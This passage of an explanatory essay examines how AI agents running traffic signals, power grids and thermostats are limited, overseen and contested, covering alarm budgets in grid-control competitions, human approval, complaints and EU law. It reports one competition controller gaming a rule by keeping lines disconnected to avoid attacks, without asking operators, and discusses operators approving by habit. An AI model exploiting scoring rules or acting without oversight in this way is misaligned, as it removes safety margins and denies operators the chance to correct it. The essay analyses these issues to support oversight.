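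However, a rate limit slows corrections as much as mistakes. If the cycle has reached 120 seconds and a crowd is building at the kerb, the signal shouldn't need another 18 minutes to return to 60. The limit should therefore apply to the agent but not to the fallback.

For traffic signals, the natural fallback is the old fixed plan. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can go back to one that worked, and having agents stop by default when a situation is uncertain. A signal could revert to the fixed plan if a camera fails, someone has waited too long, or the gate blocks several commands in a row. The city has to keep that plan up to date, though, because one from ten years ago may no longer suit the junction.

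Grid operators have no equally safe plan to return to. Yesterday's generation schedule may not meet today's demand, and after a plant fails, leaving everything as it is can overload other equipment. Their fallback has to be another working controller or a person ready to take over.

The agencies also recommend introducing agents in stages, giving them more access and independence only after each stage has gone well. A city could start by letting the agent only recommend changes, as Google's data centres did, then let it make small changes at one junction, and later along a whole corridor. The city should go back a stage after a major software upgrade, because a new version can cause harm that the old one didn't, as happened with the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' highway simulation.

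This advice comes from security specialists, who give no measurements of how much harm each precaution prevents. It is also stricter than many vendors would like. The agencies would restrict language-model agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading excludes switching power lines, even with a gate. For now, they would put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

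### What limits cost

A limit can waste far more time than it saves. Suppose the example junction runs its 120-second cycle, only five people cross each hour, and the city rules that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds. About two of the five will arrive early enough in the red to trigger the rule. If each early Walk signal cancels the time that the long cycle would have saved drivers and passengers in that cycle, they lose about 500 seconds an hour in total, while the five pedestrians together save 52 seconds.

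The rule clearly adds more total delay than it saves. A city might still want it, because it cuts a pedestrian's longest wait from 110 seconds to 60, and long waits tempt people to cross against the signal. But the city should know how much delay it would add, which it can estimate by simulating its own junctions. Because the rule applies only when someone has pressed the button, drivers lose less time than they would if the signal ran a short cycle all day.

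Limits also go out of date. The 11th edition of the US signal manual was the first update in almost 15 years, according to NACTO's *The 11th edition of the MUTCD, two years later*. A law now requires an update every four years, with the next due by December 2027, but a neighbourhood can change much faster. If a care home opens beside a crossing, the assumed walking speed of 3.5 feet per second may no longer be slow enough, and an agent would keep using it every cycle until an engineer intervened. Software permissions can go out of date too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an outdated list of permitted actions can leave an agent with access it was never meant to have. It also warns that checking permissions only when the agent starts can let an attacker exploit approvals that no longer apply.

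People may also respond badly to a limit. When TfL capped how long a stream of vehicles could keep the light green at some London crossings, more drivers ran red lights. Operators may loosen limits that hinder the system, as Surtrac's installers did in Pittsburgh when they extended the maximum green times.

Harm that no limit covers is the hardest to estimate. An agent that has to keep every crossing wait under 90 seconds can still make people wait 89, or move the delay to cyclists or to drivers on a side street. A room at 24°C with enough fresh air may still be draughty. Adding a limit for each new complaint eventually leaves the agent with no permitted action at busy times, so some of these harms are better handled with weights. If the city plots how long pedestrians wait and many of the waits fall between 80 and 90 seconds, the limit has become the normal level of service.

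## When should the agent stop and ask a person?

Some plans break no limit and could still do serious harm, such as a switching order that leaves the same neighbourhood dark for the fourth time. The agent can hand such a decision to a person, but this takes up the person's time and delays the action. Asking makes sense when the harm that a review is expected to prevent exceeds those two costs:

p × H × q > c + k × t.

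Here *p* is the chance that the proposed action is a mistake, *H* is the harm if it is, and *q* is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. On the other side, *c* is the value of the reviewer's attention used, *k* is the loss from each minute of delay, and *t* is the wait for an answer in minutes.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a mistake that would do 50,000 worth of harm, and a review catches 80% of mistakes. Asking then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 50,000 × 0.8 = 800. If a review costs 60 and each minute of delay costs 10, asking is worthwhile as long as the answer comes within 74 minutes. If the mistake would do only 3,000 worth of harm, asking prevents an expected loss of only 48, which is less than the review costs, so the agent should act alone even if it could get an answer instantly.

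The agent's estimate of *p*, the chance of a mistake, is the weakest part of this calculation. If an answer takes five minutes, asking costs 110 and is worthwhile when *p* is above 110/(50,000 × 0.8), or about 0.3%. Few controllers can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of error from a 1% chance, and one with a faulty model of the grid may be most confident when it is wrong.

Reviewers also reject some good plans. If they reject 5% of sound actions and each mistake costs 1,000, the benefit of asking falls by another 49. The downside of asking also grows with each question, because a reviewer who has already answered 30 today will give the next one less thought.

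### An alarm budget for grid controllers

RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions in 2019 for software that controls simulated grids (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). In the 2021 edition, the agents could also warn an operator that they might be about to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that they wanted to encourage useful assistants because they didn't expect fully autonomous agents to run real grids any time soon.

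Each agent ran part of a standard test network through 24 separate weeks, making a decision every five minutes. It could switch lines, rearrange connections inside a substation or change the output of power plants. About once a day, an "opponent" program cut one of ten lines for two to eight hours. Any line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically, which could overload others. The week ended in failure if any customers lost power.

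The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the agent regained 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent that had used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. The value of *c* in the rule above therefore depended on how many alarms the agent had left. With a full budget, the agent gained nothing by saving further, but with one alarm left, it had good reason to wait for a serious problem.

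An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the blackout. Any later, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier alarm was too unspecific to be useful. The agent also had to name which of three areas the trouble would start in. A week without a blackout earned 100 points for alarms, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. A blackout with a valid alarm earned

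100 × (1 − ((35 − m)/25)²) × F,

where *m* is the warning time in minutes and *F* is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for the wrong one. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but the scores they report fit only if it is there.) A 20-minute warning earned 64 points with the right area and 43 with the wrong one. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

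The two best agents did equally well at avoiding blackouts but differed in their use of alarms:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one alarm left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The winner searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily. In one January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and then had no budget for another. The winner got past the same point with four actions. It failed much later, within two hours of the end of the week, and still had an alarm left to give 20 minutes' warning.

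Of the seven warnings that didn't count, six came just ten minutes before the blackout, often after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line. Judging by their scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, so an operator who followed them would usually have started looking in the wrong place. Guessing among three areas would have got about three right.

Most alarms were also false, in the sense that no blackout followed. The winner raised about 83 alarms, or 0.63 a day, while it kept the grid running, and gave valid warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been about real dangers that it then dealt with. By the rule above, 83 reviews to catch five blackouts could still be worthwhile, because blackouts do so much harm. But the competition tested only whether agents could predict their own failures. No human operator took part, so it didn't show whether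 a person would keep taking alarms seriously after many false ones, or could have saved the grid after a valid one.

### Better controllers are harder to warn about

Marot and colleagues then tested two simple alarm rules, each with a controller that did nothing and with one that simulated many possible actions and chose the best. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might cut, and raised an alarm if this would cause a large overload. Every run ended in a blackout, and the numbers show how many had a valid warning:

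| Alarm rule | Controller that did nothing | Controller that simulated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also simulates the next line failure | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

An overload nearly always leads to failure if nobody responds, so the first rule works fairly well for a passive controller. A capable controller fixes many overloads itself, so the same rule raises needless alarms about problems the controller is about to fix. The remaining failures have more complicated causes, which the rule can't detect. A city that upgrades its controller therefore has to test its alarms again.

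The 2023 competition asked agents to flag any line failure in the next hour that they might not be able to handle. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by one of the contestants, gives the top three alert scores as 61.13, 48.97 and 46.55. The total scores fit a weight of 25% for alerts, 60% for operating the grid and 15% for using renewable energy. Artelys reports that its agent came first, and on these numbers it owed this to its alerts, since the second-placed agent was ahead on the other two measures combined. (A later paper describes another team's entry as the winner.)

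Grid2Op, the simulation software behind the competitions, has default rewards that show how a designer can set an agent's willingness to ask. After a line fails, the agent gets 2 points if it raised an alert and a blackout followed, and loses 10 if it didn't. If the grid survives, an alert costs 1 point and silence earns 1. For a chance *p* of a blackout, an alert is better than silence when

2p − (1 − p) > −10p + (1 − p),

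which means *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. If an unwarned blackout cost 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would be about 2%. A utility that accepts the default has in effect decided that its operators needn't hear about a 10% chance of a blackout.

The 2026 competition dropped warnings from the score, which now consists of 80% operating cost and 20% use of renewable energy. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg et al., 2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of 208 test weeks and made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. The controller improved its results by exploiting a competition rule that barred the opponent from attacking a region where one of the lines it could target was already out of service. Keeping such lines disconnected reduced attacks in the team's own tests from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid,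 this would remove spare capacity without preventing storms or equipment faults. An operator would want to be asked first, but the score didn't reward asking.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also trained models to predict several hours ahead whether the grid would survive a line failure. The models ranked possible actions only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.57 to 0.61, where random ranking scores 0.5. The team wanted to use the predictions to choose actions, but a useful alarm depends on a similar prediction.

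Work on warnings continues in AI4REALNET, a European research project due to end in March 2027. *AINETUS*, a slide presentation (Bessa, 2026), lists tools to predict when a controller will fail and to estimate how uncertain its predictions are, but gives no results. LF Energy, which hosts the resulting open-source software, lists it at the "sandbox" stage.

### Decisions too fast to approve

Suppose an agent runs the signals at 300 junctions and asks an operator one question per junction in every 90-second cycle, or 12,000 questions an hour. If each takes ten seconds to answer, the city needs at least 34 people doing nothing else. Hiring them wouldn't solve the problem, because a choice about whether to hold a green for approaching cars is useful for only a few seconds. The signal also has to show something while the agent waits, so the agent has already made a choice by the time the operator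 replies.

People can instead approve the rules in advance. Power grids have long worked this way. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes how operators keep flows and voltages within explicit limits, with alarms and protective equipment built in. A traffic engineer could similarly approve a range of cycle lengths for each junction. Even if that review costs 6,000, a hundred times as much as the single review in the earlier example, it covers 28,800 cycles in a month and so costs about 0.21 per cycle. But the engineer can't foresee everything, so the approval should lapse when conditions change, for example when a school opens nearby.

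Load shedding may leave an operator only minutes to act, so the utility should also set the order of disconnection beforehand, including how to count past outages. The operator can then decide whether an emergency justifies using it.

Reviewing decisions afterwards works best for small harms that happen repeatedly. If an engineer checks a random 1% of an agent's decisions, a fault that occurs 100 times has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the sample, and one that occurs 300 times has a 95% chance. Such a review would probably catch a signal that keeps skipping the Walk phase, if the log includes pedestrians and the engineer recognises the fault. It would probably miss a single disastrous decision, and would come too late to prevent the harm anyway.

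A mistake does less harm if the city can reverse it quickly. Suppose a bad timing plan costs residents 100 an hour. If the city takes 30 days to undo it, the total harm is 72,000, and with the same 2% chance of error, asking beforehand prevents an expected loss of 1,152. If the city can undo it within a day, the harm is 2,400 and asking prevents an expected loss of only 38, less than the cost of the review. Easy reversal is why Boston's engineers could experiment with the changes that Green Light suggested, many of which they later reversed. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and reversal only stops further losses.

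### What should make the agent ask?

An agent can't calculate the full rule for every decision, so it needs simpler signs that asking a person is worthwhile. The most obvious sign is that a limit is close. The alarm rules in the 2021 competition used this sign, and predicting the next overload worked better than waiting for one, though only simulated grids were tested. The other triggers below are proposals that the competition didn't test.

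An agent should trust its predictions less in unfamiliar conditions, such as a festival crowd or snow that closes a lane. It could ask a person whenever any measurement is outside its usual range, but it would then ask too often. If an agent reads 20 independent sensors and each is within its normal range 99% of the time, at least one will be outside its range 18% of the time. An agent that reads the sensors every five minutes would ask about 52 times a day. It would do better to ask only when several readings are unusual together, or when its last few predictions were badly wrong.

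The agent should ask a person before risking an irreversible harm, even an unlikely one, because *H* is large and nobody can reduce it afterwards. Harm that falls on a few people is harder to detect, since the total may look ordinary. The agent could ask whenever more than half of the outage hours in a plan fall on one circuit, or when a circuit has already been off for much longer than the others this year. The second check needs the per-circuit outage record discussed earlier.

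A cluster of complaints can reveal harm that the sensors don't measure, but some clusters happen by chance. If each of 360 junctions averages two unrelated complaints a month, about six junctions will reach a threshold of six complaints in a given month by chance. Raising the threshold to eight reduces this to about one junction every two or three months, but the agent will react later to real problems. People are also more likely to complain if they know what has gone wrong and whom to call. Lisa Bledsoe in Colorado, for example, paid a technician before she learned that her utility had locked her thermostat.

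Finally, the agent should stop and ask a person when it conflicts with another organisation's system. A traffic agent might divert cars onto a street the fire service is using, or a utility's demand-response system might cut a school's cooling just as the school's software increases it. Each agent could be within its limits and improving its own metric. Neither operator can resolve this alone, so the two organisations have to agree beforehand who decides and which system gives way in the meantime.

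### Operators who approve by habit

If 98% of an agent's proposals are sound, an operator who approves all of them without reading is right 98% of the time, and the log looks much the same as it would after careful review. Suppose that, out of habit, the operator comes to catch only 5% of mistakes instead of 80%. In the first example, asking then prevents an expected loss of 50 instead of 800, but the review still costs 60. Managers may also allow the agent to take riskier actions because they believe someone is checking.

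Marot and colleagues describe a related problem, the "out-of-the-loop" effect. Operators who supervise reliable automation stop following what it is doing, and when they suddenly have to take over, they don't know what the problem is or where it started. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Marot and colleagues cite, pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them with the rare, difficult cases. An alarm budget may reduce habitual approval, since each alarm then means more, but it gives operators even less practice. Neither paper measures how quickly operators' skills decline, and the competition's attention budget rests on an assumption about people that its organisers didn't test with human operators.

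The experiments on the agent for the Greek grid have the same gap. Mylonas and colleagues showed that their software reliably waits for approval, but not that operators approve the right actions. Even an attentive operator can't catch a mistake if the figures in the request are wrong. The software therefore fills in every number the operator sees from the grid model's own results. In the experiments without this step, only 39.2% of the language model's answers contained numbers that those results supported.

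The way an agent asks may also matter. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool for relieving overloaded power lines that offers operators several plans and leaves them in full control. Choosing among plans takes more thought than approving a single one, though an operator could still get into the habit of picking the first.

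A utility can measure how well its operators review proposals by mixing deliberately faulty ones into simulator sessions. If operators catch 16 out of 20, the best estimate of *q* is 80%, but a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 58% to 92%. The sessions would also let operators practice running the grid themselves. If *q* is low, sending operators more questions will probably lower it further, so the utility should give the agent less freedom instead.

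### What developers tell their models about side effects

When a city's agent uses a language model, the model also comes with its developer's instructions about when to act and when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells models to take extra care with actions whose side effects are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If an action depends heavily on what the user meant, the model should consider asking. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves, rather than ask about every one, while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

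The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, then its other rules, the developer who builds the product, and the user. For a traffic agent, the developer and user would be the supplier and the city. A resident waiting at the kerb is neither, so they can't give the agent instructions. The fundamental rules do protect outsiders from direct physical harm. That should rule out releasing traffic while someone is in the road, but probably not making a resident wait three minutes. A city that wants the agent to ask before lengthening a wait has to say so in its instructions.

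OpenAI's default is for the model to do nothing if two fundamental rules conflict. That is usually sensible for a model that writes emails, but a power grid or a traffic signal needs a working fallback.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful both to the people it works for and to society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Claude should therefore consider residents' interests, but the constitution doesn't say how to weigh a pedestrian's waiting time against a driver's. It is firmer about human control. If someone with the proper authority tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude may disagree but shouldn't use illegitimate means to resist, even if Claude is confident that the action would do good. Anthropic's reason is that people can't yet verify whether an AI's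 values and abilities are good enough to trust its judgement over theirs.

Under either document, an operator should be able to stop an agent that is about to disconnect a neighbourhood, but neither guarantees that the agent will ask first. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so a city still needs separate software to enforce approval, as in the Greek experiments.

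## What can residents find out, contest or switch off?

Residents can't give a city's agent instructions, but they can complain about what it does. A complaint is often the only record of a side effect, because cities rarely install sensors for harms they haven't thought of. A complaint can be useful even if the resident is wrong about the cause, since it shows where and when something went wrong.

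### What San Francisco learned from phone calls

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals went dark and mobile networks failed (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Many of Waymo's driverless taxis then stopped at the dark junctions or in traffic lanes, blocking buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

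The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator. Between 2pm and midnight, the city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It learned of 32 from calls to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints, seven from emergency calls, three from fire service leaders, and three from bus and tram drivers. These figures add up to 45, probably because some incidents were reported through more than one channel.

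The calls missed most of the stoppages in Waymo's own data. Its 829 vehicles in the area stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times, and the city recorded fewer than three incidents for every 100 of those stoppages. Coverage was a little better than that ratio implies, because a quarter of the incidents involved several vehicles. The calls also covered some of the most serious cases, with about a fifth of the incident reports mentioning emergency services and a sixth involving a blocked bus or tram.

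One stalled taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the road to the burning substation, so firefighters had to move it before more crews could get through. The utility ran the substation, the city ran the signals and Waymo ran the taxis, and none of them would have found the whole problem in its own data. A count of customers without power, for example, doesn't include an ambulance stuck behind a taxi. The SFMTA acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage itself.

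The event was simpler than a conflict between two agents that keep reacting to each other, since no AI system is known to have caused the fire and the taxis mostly stopped. But it shows that a fault in one organisation's equipment can make another's cautious default dangerous to people who use neither service.

### People who don't complain

Complaint lines miss more problems in some neighbourhoods than in others. In *Bias in smart city governance* (2021), Kontokosta and Hong compared 311 calls in Kansas City, Missouri, with a survey of residents and an assessment of street conditions. Low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report poor streets and nuisances, even though their need was greater, and their reports focused on more serious problems.

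This bias is hard to measure because the city doesn't know about the problems nobody reported. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg got round this in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2024) by using repeat reports of the same problem. Suppose that after someone reports a fallen tree, further reports arrive every two days on average in one area and every ten days in another. If people report at a steady rate, the first report probably also took about two days in one area and ten in the other. Using more than 100,000 reports from New York and 900,000 from Chicago, they found large differences in reporting speed between neighbourhoods, linked to residents' social and economic circumstances.

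A city that uses complaints to adjust an agent can shift harm to neighbourhoods where people complain less. Suppose a new signal timing plan harms 200 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 5% of them complain in the first but only 1% in the second. The city receives ten complaints from the first and two from the second. An engineer who retimes the signals to reduce complaints would move delay into the second neighbourhood, and an agent rewarded for fewer complaints could learn to do this every day. The city could divide each count by the local reporting rate, which would give 200 for both, but it would first need a good estimate of that rate.

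People also can't complain about a software decision if they don't know software made it. *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) argues that the residents most exposed to automated infrastructure, such as people who depend on public transport or live in workers' housing, may find it hardest to work out which agency is responsible. In addition to tracking complaints, a city should therefore measure waits and room temperatures at randomly chosen places, including where nobody has complained.

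### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2).

For most of the uses in Annex III, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a bank uses AI to refuse someone a loan, they can ask what part the AI played. But the European Commission's *Article 86* excludes point 2, which covers critical infrastructure, so someone whose street loses power has no such right. Article 27, which requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, also excludes point 2.

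Butt and colleagues trace the exclusion to recital 55 in the Act's preamble, which they interpret to mean that other laws for each sector are expected to provide equivalent safeguards. They argue that those laws protect the service rather than the individual. The EU's rules on electricity markets, critical infrastructure, intelligent transport and cybersecurity are designed to keep systems running, but none gives residents a right to know how an automated decision was made.

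The exclusion from Article 86 is easier to defend than the one from Article 27. A signal makes thousands of decisions a day, and few have a significant effect on any one person, so a right to have each of them explained would be of little use. But the city would carry out the Article 27 assessment only once, before the system goes into service, and it could reveal that a plan would make people wait much longer outside a care home.

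Lawmakers left both exclusions in place when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installs an AI signal system in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years before the duties apply.

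The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency", but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts signal timings is hard to classify. If a separate controller enforces the minimum crossing times, as in Pittsburgh, the supplier could argue that the agent's failure would not endanger anyone.

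The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May before the final vote, suggest otherwise. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not systems that only provide information about traffic flow. For an operator covered by the guidelines, Surtrac would therefore be high-risk and Green Light would not. The guidelines cover only operators that a national government has designated as critical, which probably excludes most software that controls school heating.

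Whether the agent is classified as a safety component makes no difference to a resident who wants an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act excludes safety components under point 2 of Annex III, and it applies to other agents only if another part of Annex III covers them. The "failure" test also does little to address side effects, because an agent that makes people wait three minutes to improve traffic flow is working as designed.

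Other EU laws fill only part of the gap. Under data protection law, people can contest some decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. Butt and colleagues point out that this right may not apply if an operator nominally supervises the system, even if the operator never looked at the decision. The right also applies only against the organisation that made the decision, not against others whose systems contributed to it. Under the revised product liability rules, people can sue only after they have suffered damage. A court can then order the supplier to disclose technical documents.

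### Finding out in California and Dubai

In San Francisco, most of the facts came out through public officials rather than through residents using an individual right to an explanation. California's Public Utilities Commission asked companies and agencies about the outage, and the city's elected supervisors questioned Waymo at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. This led to an apology and promises of better training for hotline staff, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority.

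Waymo volunteered the total number of stoppages but claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the state, so the SFMTA couldn't check how long each car had blocked the road or whether it was near a fire station. At the hearing, the company also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Residents would presumably have even less chance than city officials of getting these figures. The city has asked the state to make data on stoppages public, which would help residents and emergency planners.

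Dubai has more formal coordination between agencies but fewer rights for residents. A committee of the police, the transport authority, the electricity utility and others oversees the city's camera network. The national data protection law exempts government bodies, and Dubai's guidelines on ethical AI are voluntary. Butt and colleagues found ten documented AI systems in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and only the driverless vehicle programme was subject to binding rules specific to AI. Dubai's international financial centre, a zone with its own laws, does require organisations to let people challenge the results of autonomous systems. The transport authority could adopt a similar rule for its signals.

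Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, but it is for organisations that deploy them. It doesn't cover cases where agents from several public authorities affect the same street.

### A complaints channel across agencies

Butt and colleagues propose AgentGov-SC, a design for handling harm that arises between systems, with 25 measures in three layers. The Agent layer checks each system separately, enforces its limits and keeps a log. The Orchestration layer records which systems can affect each other, monitors for problems that spread and brings the responsible agencies together. The City layer includes a public register of AI systems and a channel for residents to contest outcomes.

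A resident who used this channel wouldn't need to know which agency was at fault. The city would have to explain the decision and the main information behind it, and tell the resident what review and remedy were available. The Orchestration layer would supply the records needed to trace a problem from one agency to another.

The paper illustrates this with an imagined afternoon on a main road in Dubai, when the temperature is above 48°C. A metro closure sends about 15,000 extra commuters onto the road, and a cable fault strains the local grid. The electricity agent cuts power to some signal controllers because it classifies them as equipment that can wait. The traffic agent doesn't have this information and lengthens the main road's green light, which pushes congestion into residential streets. Police cameras there detect more violations, and a driver gets a fine for crossing a stop line.

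With AgentGov-SC, the driver can find out how the power cut and the signal changes led to the violation, instead of being able to challenge only the fine. The design would also stop the electricity agent from cutting power to signals without clearance, and identify the linked problems as a single event after an estimated 30 minutes. In a second scenario, where a minor voltage fluctuation affects no other system, only three measures apply and the other two layers stay inactive.

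These are worked examples, and nobody has built or tested the system. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the main scenario to illustrate their own categories, so it shows that the design is coherent but not that it works. The 30 minutes is an estimate, and they found no evidence that Dubai's utility treats traffic signals as equipment that can wait. Simpler measures, such as requiring a utility to warn the traffic department before it cuts power to signals, might prevent much of the harm at lower cost.

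The proposal may also leave out the most common complaints. Its City layer is inactive when a single agent makes routine decisions and staff handle exceptions, which is how the paper classifies Dubai's signal system. The layer becomes fully active only when systems from several agencies interact. A pedestrian who waits too long because of one badly tuned signal would apparently still have to use the ordinary complaints line. A city could start by extending the channel to single systems, which would be easier than tracing a chain of events across three agencies.

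### What overrides cost

An override lets residents stop a harm while it is happening, rather than only getting an explanation afterwards. The simplest case is a thermostat, because a customer who opts out of a demand-response event mainly changes the temperature of their own home. The utility loses some of the demand reduction it was counting on, but can make up for it by enrolling more people.

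The accounts of the Colorado lockout don't give the override rate in earlier events, but the cost of allowing overrides can be estimated by assuming one. If 10% of the 22,000 homes in the earlier estimate opt out, the saving falls from 22 MW to 19.8 MW, and the utility needs about 2,440 more members to restore it. At the programme's rates, adding them would cost about $244,000 at first and then $61,000 a year. That seems a modest price for letting people leave an event when their home becomes dangerously hot.

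An override reduces the saving further if the air conditioner then runs harder than usual to cool the home down again. If each home that opts out uses 1 kW more than it would have without the event, the total saving is only 17.6 MW, and the utility needs 5,500 more members. Residents are also likely to override more often on the hottest days and towards the end of an event, when the grid may be under most strain. The utility should therefore plan for the override rate it expects on such a day, which it can estimate from the thermostats' records.

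A crossing button is a weaker override, because a pedestrian who presses it is only requesting a turn from the signal. Using it also delays other people. On Penn Avenue in Pittsburgh, people pressed the button about ten times an hour, and each crossing held up about 20 vehicles for an average of about 20 seconds. If every press caused a separate interruption, drivers together lost a little over an hour every hour, or about two seconds for each of the 1,800 vehicles. The true loss would be somewhat larger, because a queue takes time to clear. A city could publish this figure beside pedestrians' waiting times, so that residents can judge whether the signal makes people wait too long after they press.

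Overrides that need a member of staff to act can fail just when people need them most. On the night of the outage, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the supervisors that a surge in requests for remote help had slowed its response. Staffing that would have been enough for an ordinary Saturday was far too low that evening because all the cars had met the same problem at once.

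Waymo reported that the cars drove on by themselves after 96% of stoppages, and SFCTA counts at least 63 that someone had to retrieve, about 4% of the total. Though few, these cases mattered because they could block a road for far longer. To move a stalled car, firefighters first try hand signals, then contact the company through the car's speaker, and can take control only if the company releases it. A physical control that emergency crews could use without calling anyone would avoid the queue, but it would need protection against misuse.

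An override should also expire after a set time, as it does for the motorised windows in the Gothenburg school. A traffic engineer who suspends an agent for a street festival could set an expiry time, so that nobody has to remember to turn the agent back on. The city should also count overrides. If staff keep overriding the agent at the same junction, it probably needs a different limit or weight there.
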